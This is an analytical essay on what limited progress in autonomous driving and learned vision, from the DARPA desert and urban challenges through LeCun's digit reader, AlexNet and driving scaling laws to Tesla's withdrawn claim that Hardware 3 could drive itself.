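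Even so, the camera was much less reliable than the lasers. In tests on the 2004 course, the method recognised 90 percent of the drivable surface at 10 to 20 metres on flat roads, but only 55 percent beyond 50 metres on mountain roads. The team therefore didn't use the camera for steering. If the camera detected no clear road within 40 metres, Stanley slowed to 25 miles per hour and relied on its lasers.

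Stanley finished in just under 6 hours and 54 minutes. Thrun and colleagues estimate that without the camera it would still have finished, in about 7 hours and 5 minutes, but might have lost to Sandstorm.

### Other explanations for the improvement

Test driving mattered most. In December 2004 a human had to intervene about once per mile to prevent Stanley from failing seriously. By July 2005 it averaged 20 miles between failures, and it drove the last 418 miles before the qualifying round without any. If failures occur at random, a car that averages 20 miles between them has about a 1 in 700 chance of completing the 132-mile course, so most of the reliability Stanley needed came in the last three months. Carnegie Mellon's two robots covered over 3,500 kilometres of desert trails before the race, according to *A Robust Approach to High-Speed Navigation for Unrehearsed Desert Terrain*.

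Testing isn't really a rival to the software explanation, since it worked by exposing faults that programmers then fixed. But it does take months of driving, which a faster on-board computer would hardly shorten. (The Stanford team also replayed recorded sensor data through its software, and faster computers might have helped there.)

The second course may also have been easier. It began on a dry lake bed and its worst mountain pass came at the end, while Sandstorm met a mountain hairpin at mile seven in 2004, so distances in the two races are not strictly comparable. DARPA also described the 2005 route in slightly more detail, with about 22 waypoints per mile instead of 18. But the teams didn't know the route any better, since DARPA again kept it secret until a few hours before the start and had barred them from the area since July.

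Stanford's tests on the 2004 course are better evidence. In December 2004, Stanley drove the first 8.5 miles, further than any vehicle had got in the race. In July 2005, it covered the whole course except the public roads, but had six failures that would each have ended a race. So the old course was still too hard for Stanley three months before its victory, though the car had improved a lot on the same ground since December.

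Better sensors explain less of the improvement between 2004 and 2005. Sandstorm already had lasers, radar and stereo cameras in 2004. Team DAD built the most advanced new sensor of 2005, a rotating unit with 64 lasers, but its vehicle went 26 miles and came twelfth. Stanford tested stereo cameras and radar, then raced without either. The radar spotted large obstacles well, but its USB driver sometimes stalled the computer.

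Newcomers can explain at most part of the improvement between 2004 and 2005. Applications rose from 106 to 195, and a larger field is more likely to contain a winner, but Carnegie Mellon, which had led in 2004, also improved and took second and third place in 2005.

In the 2004 race, Sandstorm hit three fence posts and a boulder before getting stuck in a hairpin turn (Urmson, Anhalt and colleagues, 2004, *High Speed Navigation of Unrehearsed Terrain*). It failed to perceive or avoid hazards that the sensors of the time could readily detect. DARPA called the 2005 race "in large measure a software race", and the evidence supports this. Good software and the months of driving needed to debug it were scarce, and few people had been providing either before the prize. According to Scientific American's *Robot Race Backgrounder*, some veteran roboticists had expected the challenge to go unmet for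 years, so they seem to have underestimated what a concentrated effort could do with existing machines.

The comparison is evidence of the margin in 2004, when computers were already adequate, but it provides little evidence of when they became adequate. None of this therefore shows that Stanley could have raced in 1995.

### The Urban Challenge of 2007

In the desert, the robots never had to deal with moving traffic. When Stanley caught up with a slower robot, officials stopped the slower one so that Stanley could drive round it as a stationary obstacle. DARPA's third race, held in November 2007 on a disused air base in California, required vehicles to merge, overtake, park and take turns at junctions among about 50 cars with human drivers.

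| | 2004 | 2005 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course | 229 km, desert | 212 km, desert | 85 km, streets and some dirt road |
| Starters | 15 | 23 | 11 |
| Finishers | 0 | 5 | 6, of which 3 had no human help |
| Leading vehicle | Sandstorm | Stanley | Boss |
| Its processors | 4 Itanium, 6 Xeon | 6 Pentium M, 3 used for driving | 10 Core 2 Duo |

Boss, from Carnegie Mellon, won in 4 hours and 10 minutes. It had ten dual-core processors running at 2.16 GHz, according to *Autonomous Driving in Urban Environments* (Urmson, Anhalt and colleagues, 2008). That gave it 20 cores, compared with the three Stanley had driven on. The task was also much harder, so this race can't separate the effects of hardware from those of software as the desert races can.

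A shortcut in Boss's software is a small sign that computing time was still worth saving. Before searching for a path, Boss's planner for open areas quickly checked whether something was blocking the destination. Because of a bug, the check used an outdated list of moving vehicles. Boss waited for a car that had already left, then turned round and took a detour of 2.7 kilometres. A faster computer might have made the check unnecessary, but fixing the bug would also have prevented the detour.

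The new sensor probably mattered more. Velodyne, the company behind Team DAD, had turned its rotating laser sensor into a product. It used 64 beams to scan the full circle around the car to a range of 70 metres. Carnegie Mellon and several other teams used it. Urmson and colleagues say it came close to meeting the needs of urban driving, but its resolution was too coarse at long range and it was too unwieldy for ordinary cars.

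### Lasers and maps instead of camera recognition

A program using a camera has to work out how far away things are, and what they are, from brightness and colour, while a laser range finder measures distance directly. The Stanford Cart had needed minutes to locate about 100 points, but Stanley's five lasers delivered about 68,000 per second before its computers did any vision processing. A coarse three-dimensional picture from cameras took 1,000 MIPS on Moravec's ladder, and lasers supplied a better one without that processing.

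Carnegie Mellon's team chose to rely mainly on lasers and radar, partly because of its own skills. It also judged direct measurements of distance and speed to be more useful than camera images, which contain more information but are harder to interpret.

Maps also replaced some of the computer vision. Dickmanns's vans had to find the road in every image, but Boss's engineers had traced the roads by hand from aerial photographs before the race, so Boss only had to work out where it was on the map. It got a first estimate from satellite positioning, then corrected it by using lasers pointed at the ground to detect painted lane markings, which are brighter than the asphalt. The correction exceeded half a metre for more than 16 minutes of the race and peaked at 2.5 metres, an error large enough to put Boss in the wrong lane if left uncorrected. The team had also written software to estimate the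 shape of an unknown road, but left it switched off because the map was good enough.

In 2004 Carnegie Mellon employed 14 people to edit Sandstorm's route in the few hours before the start. Mistakes in a map could confuse a car. In a qualifying run, Boss stopped for about 20 seconds because its engineers had drawn some lanes wrongly, which led it to predict that oncoming cars would enter its lane.

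These substitutes located objects but couldn't identify them. Stanley couldn't distinguish tall grass from rocks. Boss counted an object as a vehicle if it was in a lane or a parking lot and had recently moved, so it waited as long behind a barrel as behind a stopped car. It also once mistook a cloud of its own dust for an obstacle. No program of the time could reliably recognize objects in camera images, and this only became practical with later neural networks. Lasers and maps therefore changed which input was binding. A car driving by camera alone would still have needed better vision software, and perhaps more computing power to run it.

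### From a closed course to public roads

DARPA's course had no pedestrians or traffic lights, so it left out most of the situations in which recognition matters. A laser can't detect the colour of a traffic light, and a car needs to recognise a child to predict what the child might do. Urmson and colleagues also list varied weather and dense traffic among the remaining difficulties.

The organisers could help the vehicles in ways that city authorities can't. Just before the start, a giant television screen near the starting area apparently jammed Boss's satellite receivers, and officials switched it off. They also stopped every vehicle on the course at once while Boss was swerving to avoid an oncoming robot that it had wrongly detected as entering its lane.

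Boss was still far from driverless operation. Urmson and colleagues identified three occasions in the race when it might have asked a human for assistance, or about one every 28 kilometres. It had driven more than 3,000 kilometres in testing, and its engineers had checked it against more than 250 driving situations. They warned that relying on a list of situations makes it too easy to build a car that passes the tests but can't cope with a varied world, and called validation "an unsolved problem".

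Abuelsamid (2018), in *Explosion in compute power enables automated driving*, calls Boss a proof of concept without much practical use. That seems fair, but the races offer little support for the title's claim about computing power, since by 2007 a car could handle simple traffic on a mapped course with computers that anyone could buy. Google soon recruited engineers from both the Stanford and Carnegie Mellon teams to try the same approach on public roads.

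## Learned vision, from digit reading to driving

Boss could tell that something was in its lane, but not whether it was a car or a barrel. Engineers later solved much of this problem with *convolutional networks*, programs that learn to recognise images from labelled examples. Yann LeCun's group at Bell Laboratories was already using one to read handwritten US postcodes in 1989, two years after VaMoRs drove on the Autobahn. But most vision researchers took little interest until 2012, when a much larger network won a contest in recognising photographs. People still disagree about whether the 23-year delay was due to processors, data or know-how.

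### How a convolutional network learns

*Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (Le Cun, Boser and colleagues, 1989) describes a network small enough to follow step by step. Its input is an image of a digit, shrunk to 16 by 16 grey pixels. A unit in the first layer takes a patch of 5 by 5 pixels, multiplies each pixel by a number called a weight, and adds up the results. With suitable weights, the sum is large when the patch contains a particular feature, such as a vertical edge. The network repeats this calculation with the same weights at 576 positions, which produces a map of where the feature occurs. The first layer makes four such maps, each with its own weights.

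The next layer averages each 2-by-2 block of units, so a slightly shifted or distorted digit gives nearly the same result. A third layer detects combinations of features in the smaller maps, a fourth averages again, and ten output units give a score for each digit. Reading one digit takes about 98,000 multiplications, but the network has only 2,578 adjustable numbers because it reuses them at many positions.

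Nobody sets the weights by hand. They start at random, and training repeats four steps for each labelled image:

1. Run the network on the image.
2. Compare the ten scores with the right answer.
3. Work backwards through the layers to calculate how a small change in each weight would affect the error. This is called *backpropagation*.
4. Change each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

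Recognising an image requires only step 1. Training also requires step 3, which takes roughly twice as many calculations as step 1, so each training example takes about three times as much computation as one recognition. Training also goes through the whole collection many times. In *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition*, LeCun, Boser and colleagues (1989) trained a closely related network on 7,291 digits and went through them 23 times. Those 167,693 presentations took about 500,000 times as much computation as reading one digit.

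Training either network took about three days on a Sun workstation. Once trained, the network with 2,578 adjustable numbers could classify more than 30 digits per second on a commercial signal-processing chip in a PC. The hardware needed to run a digit reader was therefore already on sale in 1989, so if hardware limited the method, it did so during training. Sackinger, Boser and Jackel, also at Bell Laboratories, later added a special neural-network chip that ran networks 10 to 100 times faster still.

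### Karpathy's re-run of the 1989 network

In 2022 Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's director of AI, rebuilt the network that LeCun's group had trained on 7,291 digits. It had 9,760 adjustable weights. The original training took three days, and a laptop trained the rebuilt network in about 90 seconds, roughly 3,000 times as fast. It misread 4.1 percent of the test digits, compared with 5.0 percent for the original.

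Karpathy then added methods that are now standard, one after another, without enlarging the network or collecting more digits. After that, he tried a larger dataset.

| Version | Training digits | Passes through them | Errors on 2,007 test digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 method, rebuilt | 7,291 | 23 | 82 |
| With a modern measure of error | 7,291 | 23 | 87 |
| And a modern rule for adjusting weights | 7,291 | 23 | 72 |
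| And copies shifted by up to one pixel | 7,291 | 60 | 43 |
| And dropout, with simpler units | 7,291 | 80 | 32 |
| 1989 method, more data | 50,000 | 100 | 54 |
| All modern methods, more data | 50,000 | Not reported | 24 |

*Dropout* switches off randomly chosen units during training, so the network can't rely too heavily on any one of them. Like the shifted copies, it counters *overfitting*, in which a network memorises its training examples instead of learning what they have in common.

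Better methods alone removed about 60 percent of the errors, and seven times as much data alone removed about a third. Karpathy found that using more computation alone, by making extra training passes with the old method and data, hardly improved the result.

But both gains would have required more training time in 1989. Karpathy estimated that the modern methods would have stretched training from three days to almost twelve. Going through 50,000 digits 100 times means 5 million presentations, about 30 times the original number, which would have taken the workstation three months. LeCun's group would have needed a faster computer to get the full benefit of 50,000 labelled digits.

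Karpathy eventually ran out of easy improvements. Larger gains would probably have required a larger network, which needs more calculations per image in training and use. Many later inventions also help only in networks much larger than this one. Someone in 1989 with today's knowledge could therefore have improved the digit reader a lot, but would eventually have needed a bigger computer.

The re-run has several weaknesses as a swap experiment. Karpathy tested new methods at the old scale but not on the old workstation, so the figure of twelve days is an estimate. The original dataset has probably not survived, so he approximated it by shrinking digits from a later collection. He also had to guess some of the network's connections. He reported the effect of every change on the same test digits, so if those results guided his choices, the final error rates are somewhat too low.

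A more serious limitation is that Karpathy already knew which methods work. At three days per run, trying 100 ideas one after another would have taken a workstation ten months. The same 100 runs take two and a half hours on his laptop. The experiment shows that the computers of 1989 could have run much better methods, but not that anybody could have discovered those methods with them. Researchers may have had enough compute for one training run but too little for the experiments needed to find better methods.

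Much faster computers existed, as they had during Moravec's plateau. *An Implementation of Back-Propagation Learning on GF11, a Large SIMD Parallel Computer* (Witbrock and Zagha, 1989) describes training networks on an experimental IBM machine with 566 processors, which handled 900 million connections per second. At that rate, training the digit reader would have taken about 12 seconds, less than on Karpathy's laptop. In practice it would have taken longer, because a tiny network that learns from one image at a time can't keep 566 processors busy. Still, the comparison suggests that researchers were limited by their access to fast machines, which could already be built.

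### AlexNet in 2012

Digits are easy to classify because the images are small and there are only ten possible answers. Photographs require a larger network and many more examples. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017) reprints the 2012 paper on the network now known as AlexNet and adds remarks on why it succeeded.

The pictures came from ImageNet, a collection of over 15 million photographs from the web. People labelled them through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small jobs. Earlier labelled collections typically held tens of thousands of images. From 2010, an annual contest used about 1.2 million of the ImageNet photographs, in 1,000 categories.

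Contestants could give five guesses for each picture, and the error rate was the share of pictures for which all five were wrong. AlexNet won the 2012 contest with an error rate of 15.3 percent, against 26.2 percent for the second-best entry. The winning entry averaged the predictions of seven networks, two of which had first trained on all 15 million pictures, but a single network trained only on the contest pictures still reached 18.2 percent.

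| | Digit reader, 1989 | AlexNet, 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 7,291 | 1.2 million |
| Categories | 10 | 1,000 |
| Adjustable weights | 9,760 | 60 million |
| Passes through the images | 23 | About 90 |
| Training hardware | One workstation | Two graphics cards |
| Training time | 3 days | 5 to 6 days |

AlexNet needs about 1.4 billion calculations to recognise one picture. Assuming it needed three times as many for each of the 108 million times it was shown a picture in training, training it took about 7 million times as much computation as training the digit reader. The training lasted less than twice as long, so the effective speed of training had risen about 4 million-fold in 23 years, doubling about once a year. This matches Moravec's rate, although the figure includes better software as well as faster chips.

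The workstation of 1989 would have needed almost 60,000 years to train AlexNet. Even IBM's experimental machine would have needed nearly three years at the speed Witbrock and Zagha measured. A lack of training compute therefore ruled out AlexNet in 1989, though it didn't rule out the digit reader.

### Graphics chips, labelled pictures or training methods

There is a strong case that graphics chips made AlexNet possible. They were designed for video games, but they can also do thousands of a neural network's multiplications at the same time. Krizhevsky and colleagues trained AlexNet on two gaming cards that cost about $500 each at launch. They wrote that the main limits on the network's size were the cards' memory and how long they were willing to spend on training. Each card had only 3 gigabytes of memory, so they split the network across both. This lowered the error by 1.2 percentage points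 compared with a network on one card that had half as many feature maps in its convolutional layers. They expected further gains simply from waiting for faster cards and bigger datasets.

In 2017, however, they credited the researchers who had built ImageNet with the "essential missing ingredient." Their results support this. AlexNet overfitted badly even with 1.2 million pictures, until its designers added altered copies of the pictures and used dropout. Without the altered copies, they would have had to use a much smaller network. A network as large as AlexNet would have had little chance of working well with only 30,000 pictures.

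Training methods also mattered, partly because they saved computation. AlexNet's units replaced every negative sum with zero instead of applying the smooth curve that was standard before. In a small test network, this change cut the training steps needed to reach a given error to a sixth, about the same gain as a computer six times faster. The team said it could not have experimented with such large networks otherwise. Dropout, another method AlexNet used, roughly doubled the number of steps.

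Every team in the 2012 contest had the same pictures and could have bought the same graphics cards, so the method explains why AlexNet beat its rivals. But a team with AlexNet's method in 2002 would have had neither the pictures nor the cards. As with the vans of the 1980s and 1990s, methods explain the differences between groups working at the same time better than they explain progress over the years.

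*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) makes the strongest claim for hardware. A research idea wins the hardware lottery if it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Most of the ideas behind deep networks had been in place since the 1980s, but ordinary processors suit neural networks badly because they handle instructions largely one at a time and pass data through a narrow channel to memory. Special neural chips appeared in the 1980s and 1990s, but without a consumer market nobody could afford to keep improving them. Graphics chips, developed for video games, later happened to suit neural networks.

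Hooker gives the example of a network that learned to recognise cats, for which Google used 16,000 processor cores in 2012. A year later, another group did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips. Hooker also cites *capsule networks*, a proposed alternative to convolutional networks, as an idea that current hardware puts at a disadvantage. They run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very poorly on graphics chips, which suit the large matrix multiplications of standard networks. Researchers may therefore drop such an idea before they learn whether it is any good.

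The main objection to Hooker's account of the delay is that it leaves out training images. A laboratory given AlexNet's graphics cards in 1995 would still have had no ImageNet. *The Oral History of AI*, for which the Edge AI and Vision Alliance drew on LeCun's recollections, attributes the small number of early applications to a lack of training data. Data was expensive, and nobody could collect it quickly from the internet.

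Hooker also overstates the limits of ordinary processors when she writes that they made it impossible to train networks with several layers. LeCun's group trained such networks on a workstation, and the Google example shows that a rich company could do without graphics chips even in 2012. Chips built for gaming happened to suit deep learning, and they probably made it affordable for a university team some years earlier than it would otherwise have been. Hooker admits that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware, so the argument about ideas that lost out is difficult to test.

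The dates also fit a shortage of several inputs at once. Researchers had begun training small networks on graphics chips by the mid-2000s. ImageNet's creators described it in 2009, the contest began in 2010, AlexNet's cards went on sale late that year, and dropout appeared in 2012. With more computing power alone, researchers would have trained a network that memorised a small collection of pictures, and with more pictures alone, they would have had a collection too large to train a network on. Strictly speaking, neither training compute nor labelled data was the binding constraint during the 1990s, since more of either alone would not have brought AlexNet much sooner.

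Data and hardware weren't entirely independent, however. ImageNet needed a web full of digital photographs and a way to hire thousands of people online, and cheap computers had made both possible. People who disagree about whether data or hardware was the bottleneck may partly be describing the same cause.

### Running the networks in a car

Taking a second to label a photograph is usually acceptable, but it is far too slow for a car on a motorway. AlexNet would have been fast enough, since processing ten pictures per second would have used about 1 percent of the peak speed of one of the graphics cards that trained it. But AlexNet only names what a small picture shows. A car needs networks that locate every vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian in a larger image and follow their movements.

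In 2018 Lin, Zhang and colleagues, in *The Architectural Implications of Autonomous Driving*, built a complete system of this kind from the best published programs. For each camera image, it did the following:

1. A detection network found vehicles, bicycles, traffic signs and pedestrians.
2. A tracking network followed each object from one image to the next.
3. In parallel with detection and tracking, a localisation program compared landmarks with a stored map to find the car's position.
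4. Other programs combined the results and planned the car's path and speed.

The team argued that the car must finish all of this within 100 milliseconds and produce a new result at least ten times per second. People typically take 600 milliseconds to react when they expect an interruption and 850 when they don't, but their fastest actions take 100 to 150 milliseconds, and the car should be faster than that. The limit also has to hold in the slowest cases, because some delays can be dangerously long even when the average is acceptable. At ten images per second, a delay that affects one image in 10,000 occurs about every 17 minutes.

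On a server with 16 ordinary processor cores, detection took up to 7.7 seconds, tracking 1.3 seconds and localisation 0.3 seconds. Combining the results and planning took less than a millisecond. The neural networks accounted for about 99 percent of the detection and tracking time. Together those two tasks took 9 seconds, about 90 times the limit. In that time, a car at 100 kilometres per hour would travel 250 metres.

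The team then moved the slow parts to other kinds of chip. Graphics cards cut the worst delays by a factor of 169, which brings 9 seconds down to about 54 milliseconds. Custom chips cut them by a factor of 93, which by the same calculation brings them just under the limit. Reprogrammable chips cut them by only a factor of 10 and remained far too slow.

Besides needing a fast computer, a self-driving car has little electricity to spare and must get rid of the computer's heat. A computer with one ordinary processor and three graphics cards draws about 1 kilowatt, enough to warm the passenger cabin by 10 degrees Celsius in a minute if nothing removes the heat. Every 100 watts of computing needs another 77 watts of cooling. Lin and colleagues calculated that this computer would shorten the range of an electric Chevrolet Bolt by 6 percent on its own, and by 11.5 percent with cooling and map storage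 included.

According to a summary of the study *The architectural implications of autonomous driving*, the only designs that met the time limit and reduced the car's range by less than 5 percent ran both networks on custom chips. None of the designs could process Quad HD video fast enough, although the higher resolution would have made recognition more accurate. On-board compute therefore limited how accurately a car could recognize its surroundings in 2018, even with perfectly trained networks.

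Boss could not have run these networks in 2007, even if someone had already trained them. Lin and colleagues' 16-core server was 90 times too slow, and Boss had 20 cores that were each slower than the server's. The factor of 90 applies only to the networks in the study, since a leaner network might have run much faster with some loss of accuracy. But learned vision would probably still have needed a different kind of computer in the car, as well as better training.

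On-board compute was a separate limit from training compute. A laboratory short of training compute can wait longer or rent more machines, but a car has to finish its computation within 100 milliseconds on the power it carries, however much its maker spends on training.

### Scaling laws for driving

Researchers have since measured how much driving networks improve with more training compute and data. A *scaling law* is a formula fitted to such measurements, and similar laws were already known for language models. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) carried out the largest study of this kind, *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, at Waymo, the driverless taxi company that grew out of Google's project.

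Their networks took in a simplified description of the scene over the past 5 seconds, rather than camera images. It included road lines, traffic lights, and the positions and speeds of road users. From this, a network predicted the movements of eight road users over the next 11 seconds, one small step at a time, much as a language model predicts words. The recording of what happened next provided the correct answer, so nobody had to label these examples by hand. That removes much of the shortage of labeled examples that held back image recognition, although the perception system that produces the descriptions still needs its own training data.

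The data covered 447,000 hours and 5.6 million miles of driving by humans, which the team cut into 541 million overlapping examples. It trained 84 networks with between 0.9 million and 118 million parameters (adjustable numbers, mostly weights). Each of seven compute budgets paid for either a large network with few examples or a small network with many, and the team looked for the best compromise. The lowest prediction error at each budget fitted the formula

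L(C) = a × C^b + L∞

where L is the error, C is training compute, b is a negative exponent, and L∞ is a floor that more compute can't lower. The best number of parameters grew in proportion to C^0.63 and the best number of examples in proportion to C^0.44. With ten times the compute, a developer should therefore make the network about 4.3 times as large and use about 2.8 times as many examples. The uncertainties of 0.08 and 0.06 in the exponents make these multipliers rough.

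For the same training compute, the best driving network was about 50 times smaller than the best language model, and so needed far more data. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest this is partly because most driving is uneventful, so a network needs a lot of driving data to learn the rare situations. They also think driving may require less stored knowledge than language.

Small networks run quickly, so better training can improve a car without a proportionally faster on-board computer. On-board compute can also replace some training compute. A small network matched a larger one by generating more candidate futures, until the extra candidates stopped helping and the larger network needed less compute.

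A network that predicts accurately can still drive badly, because a small error can carry the car into situations that no human driver got into. The team therefore also let the networks drive in simulation for 30 seconds at a time, and failures fell as training compute rose. A failure was either a collision or much more or less progress than a human driver had made, so the test measured resemblance to human driving as much as safety.

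The study covered little more than a hundredfold range of compute, which Baniodeh and colleagues say is too narrow to establish a law for driving performance. The error was also already levelling off towards a minimum. This might be because road users are partly unpredictable, in which case no amount of compute would help. It might also be because of the limited dataset, the overlap between examples or the simplified input, all of which engineers can change.

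The floor greatly affects forecasts. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives the simpler relation, in which error is proportional to a power of the amount of data and has no floor, so enough data achieves any target. If the exponent were −0.1, for example, halving the error would take 1,024 times as much data. With a floor above the target, no amount would be enough. Two formulas may fit the same measurements almost equally well and still give very different dates for driverless cars.

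NVIDIA's researchers came closer to separating data from compute in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), by training the same network on between 100,000 and 2 million video segments for a fixed number of steps. With 100,000 segments the network overfitted, and its prediction error was 1.016 metres even when they stopped training early. The error fell to 0.880 metres with 500,000 segments, but only to 0.874 with 2 million. At that network size and training budget, data was the binding constraint at 100,000 segments but hardly limited performance at 500,000. A larger network might well have made better use of the additional segments.

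The kind of data a developer adds also matters. Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems*, divided driving data into groups and fitted a separate scaling law to each. They then repeatedly added data from the group expected to bring the largest improvement. This method beat other ways of choosing data on a benchmark of how well a planner follows driving rules, while using up to 80 percent fewer examples. Hours of driving are therefore a poor measure of how much useful data a company has.

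Memory still limits the size of a network, as it did for AlexNet. *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* (2026) fits power laws with a floor to networks that generate driving videos, to decide whether to use extra compute for a larger network, more training steps or more data. The largest network that fit in memory during training on four NVIDIA H100 chips had 9 billion parameters, 150 times as many as AlexNet.

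Scaling laws can help a carmaker plan its next training run, and the carmaker can send the improved network to cars already on the road, but the on-board computer is much harder to change. The carmaker has to choose that computer before anyone knows how large a network driverless operation will need. Tesla had already chosen by 2016, when it announced that its new cars carried enough computing power to drive themselves.

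## Tesla's claim that its cars already carried enough computing power

Tesla announced in October 2016 that every car it was building had the hardware for full self-driving. It said that only the software was missing and that owners would receive it later as an update. This was a claim of hardware overhang in the looser sense, and it is easier to test than most because Tesla sold the hardware to millions of people and then spent ten years writing the software.

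Tesla also sold a software package called Full Self-Driving (FSD), which was eventually supposed to drive the car without supervision. Buyers paid extra for it, at times as much as $15,000, according to Quartz. As of December 2026, customers' cars still need a driver who is ready to take over.

### From the 2016 computer to AI5

The 2016 cars had eight cameras, a radar, twelve ultrasonic sensors and a Drive PX 2 computer from the chip company NVIDIA. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, called the computer "basically a supercomputer in a car". It could do up to 12 trillion FLOP per second, about as many as a $700 graphics card of the time.

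Tesla was already planning a replacement. WikiChip dates the first work on Tesla's own chip to 2016, when, by the company's account, no chip on the market suited the job. This doesn't prove that the engineers disbelieved the October announcement, since they may have wanted a cheaper computer, and the new one turned out to cost about a fifth less. But in late 2018, two years after the announcement, Karpathy said his team at Tesla had trained large networks that the computers in cars on the road were too slow to run, so on-board compute was holding back an improvement that Tesla had ready.

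The replacement, Hardware 3, went into new cars from early 2019. Perspectives' *Tesla Full Self Driving ASIC* lists the computer's design goals as at least 50 TOPS on less than 100 watts, in a box that would fit older Teslas. Tesla said the new computer could process 2,300 images per second, compared with 110 for its predecessor. People who had bought FSD outright with an older computer got the new one free. Tesla again told buyers that their cars had all the hardware they needed.

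NVIDIA disagreed with Tesla about how much computing power was enough. NVIDIA's *Tesla Raises the Bar for Self-Driving Carmakers* puts Hardware 3 at 144 TOPS and compares it with the company's own self-driving computer, which ran at 320 TOPS. NVIDIA was selling that computer, so it had as much interest in a high estimate of the power needed as Tesla had in a low one.

Hardware 4, which Tesla now calls AI4, followed in January 2023. Musk announced its successor, AI5, in 2024 and expected it in January 2026. At Tesla's shareholder meeting on 3 December 2026, he put volume production at around the second quarter of 2027, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026).

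| Computer | In cars from | Arithmetic speed | Memory | Memory bandwidth per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware 2 (NVIDIA) | October 2016 | 12 trillion FLOP per second | Not reported | Not reported |
| Hardware 3 (two chips) | Early 2019 | 144 TOPS | 8 GB | 68 GB/s by design, about 28 GB/s in effect |
| AI4 (two chips) | January 2023 | 3 to 8 times Hardware 3, according to Musk | 32 GB | 224 GB/s |
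| AI5 (one chip) | Not planned for cars | 2,000 to 2,500 TOPS | 72 GB | About 5 times AI4 |

Several of these figures are uncertain. A 2023 teardown found 16 GB of memory in an AI4 computer, half of what Musk has since stated. The AI5 speed and memory come from HardverFokusz.hu's *Elon Musk bejelentette a Tesla AI5 és AI6 chipeket* (2026), a Hungarian report on Tesla's decision to cut the chip's memory. IBTimes UK's *Tesla Cut AI Chip Memory Specs for Optimus* (2026) explains that Tesla made the cut because it wanted to make more chips for its humanoid robots, and that Musk expected almost no loss of performance. The bandwidth multiple comes from TeslaMagz and predates the cut. Tom's Hardware estimated a bandwidth of 768 to 1,536 GB/s from a photograph of the chip, but assumed a faster type of memory than later reports describe.

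### How Tesla withdrew the claim for Hardware 3

Musk first expressed doubt in October 2024, when he told investors there was "some chance" that Hardware 3 would never be safe enough to drive unsupervised (Electrek, *Elon Musk finally admits Tesla’s HW3 might not support full self-driving*). He promised FSD buyers a free upgrade if it was not. In January 2025 he said that Tesla would have to replace the computers in their cars. In October 2025 the finance chief, Vaibhav Taneja, partly took this back, saying that Tesla had "not completely given up on hardware 3" (Electrek, 2025).

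On 22 April 2026 Musk said that Hardware 3 "simply does not have the capability" for unsupervised driving because it has an eighth of AI4's memory bandwidth. About 4 million cars have Hardware 3. Bloomberg Law's *Musk Offers Amends for Teslas Lacking the Ability to Self-Drive* (2026) notes that their cameras weren't good enough either, although Musk was still defending them in 2024. The cameras in AI4 cars have about five times as many pixels.

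Musk offered FSD buyers a discount on a newer car or a retrofit of the computer and cameras. Tesla would set up "microfactories" in large cities to do the retrofits. Six months later, shareholder votes ranked a question about free upgrades fifth for the October earnings call. *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla skipped it and answered lower-ranked questions. In December, Musk mentioned a discount or a transfer of the software to a new car, and *Tesla HW3* (Schock, 2026) concludes that the retrofit is practically dead.

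At the same December meeting, Musk gave a new explanation for the low bandwidth. He said Hardware 3 should have had a third of AI4's bandwidth, but a flaw in a controller on the chip had reduced it to an eighth. According to IT之家's *影响全球约400万辆特斯拉汽车，马斯克承认HW3硬件有缺陷* (2026), a Chinese news report, he blamed a component design bought from another company. He didn't name the supplier or say when Tesla had discovered the flaw. Before the meeting, Tesla had said that self-driving needed more computing power than it had expected.

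The April admission is fairly credible because it could cost Tesla money. Owners were already suing, and Miami Herald's *Elon Musk just made an admission about Tesla* points out that the statement supports their case. Tesla does gain something, since owners who accept that the old computer is inadequate may buy a new car. The December explanation serves Tesla much more, because it blames a supplier for Tesla's mistaken promise. The German magazine Hardwareluxx was sceptical, and Schilling (2026), in *Chipfehler*, calls the flaw the "supposed" reason.

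The published specifications fit Musk's account. WikiChip lists a 128-bit memory connection for Hardware 3, which moves 16 bytes at a time, 4.266 billion times per second. That is 68 GB/s, a little under a third of AI4's 224 GB/s. An eighth of 224 is 28 GB/s, so the flaw would have reduced Hardware 3's bandwidth by about 60 percent. One Electrek article gives AI4 about 384 GB/s instead, but that would make the intended ratio nearer a sixth than a third, so 224 fits better with what Musk said. If AI4 also falls short of its rated bandwidth in practice, Hardware 3 gets even less than 28 GB/s.

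### Why bandwidth limits a large network

A network's weights take up too much memory to keep on the chip. Each Hardware 3 chip has 64 megabytes of fast on-chip memory, 32 for each of its two neural-network processors. If a network has 2 billion one-byte weights, about 97 percent of them must stay in main memory outside the chip, and the chip must read them in again each time it runs the network.

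Data centres can reduce this cost by processing many images together, so that each weight they fetch serves all of them. A car can't wait for a batch of images to accumulate. Tesla therefore designed the chip to work efficiently on one input at a time, as WikiChip Fuse's *Inside Tesla’s Neural Processor In The FSD Chip* describes. If the network runs 30 times per second, the chip has to read

2 GB per frame × 30 frames per second = 60 GB per second.

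Hardware 3 could just manage this at 68 GB/s. At 28 GB/s it can run the network only 14 times per second. The highest possible frame rates for networks of various sizes are as follows, if 30 frames per second is all the car needs:

| Weights read per frame | Bandwidth needed for 30 frames per second | Frame rate at 28 GB/s | Frame rate at 68 GB/s | Frame rate at 224 GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 GB | 15 GB/s | 30 | 30 | 30 |
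| 1 GB | 30 GB/s | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| 2 GB | 60 GB/s | 14 | 30 | 30 |
| 4 GB | 120 GB/s | 7 | 17 | 30 |

These sizes are illustrative, and a real system does somewhat worse because it also moves camera images and intermediate results through the same memory. At 100 kilometres per hour, a car travels just under a metre between frames at 30 frames per second, and 4 metres at 7 frames per second. The lower rate is also below the ten results per second that Lin and colleagues considered the minimum for safe driving.

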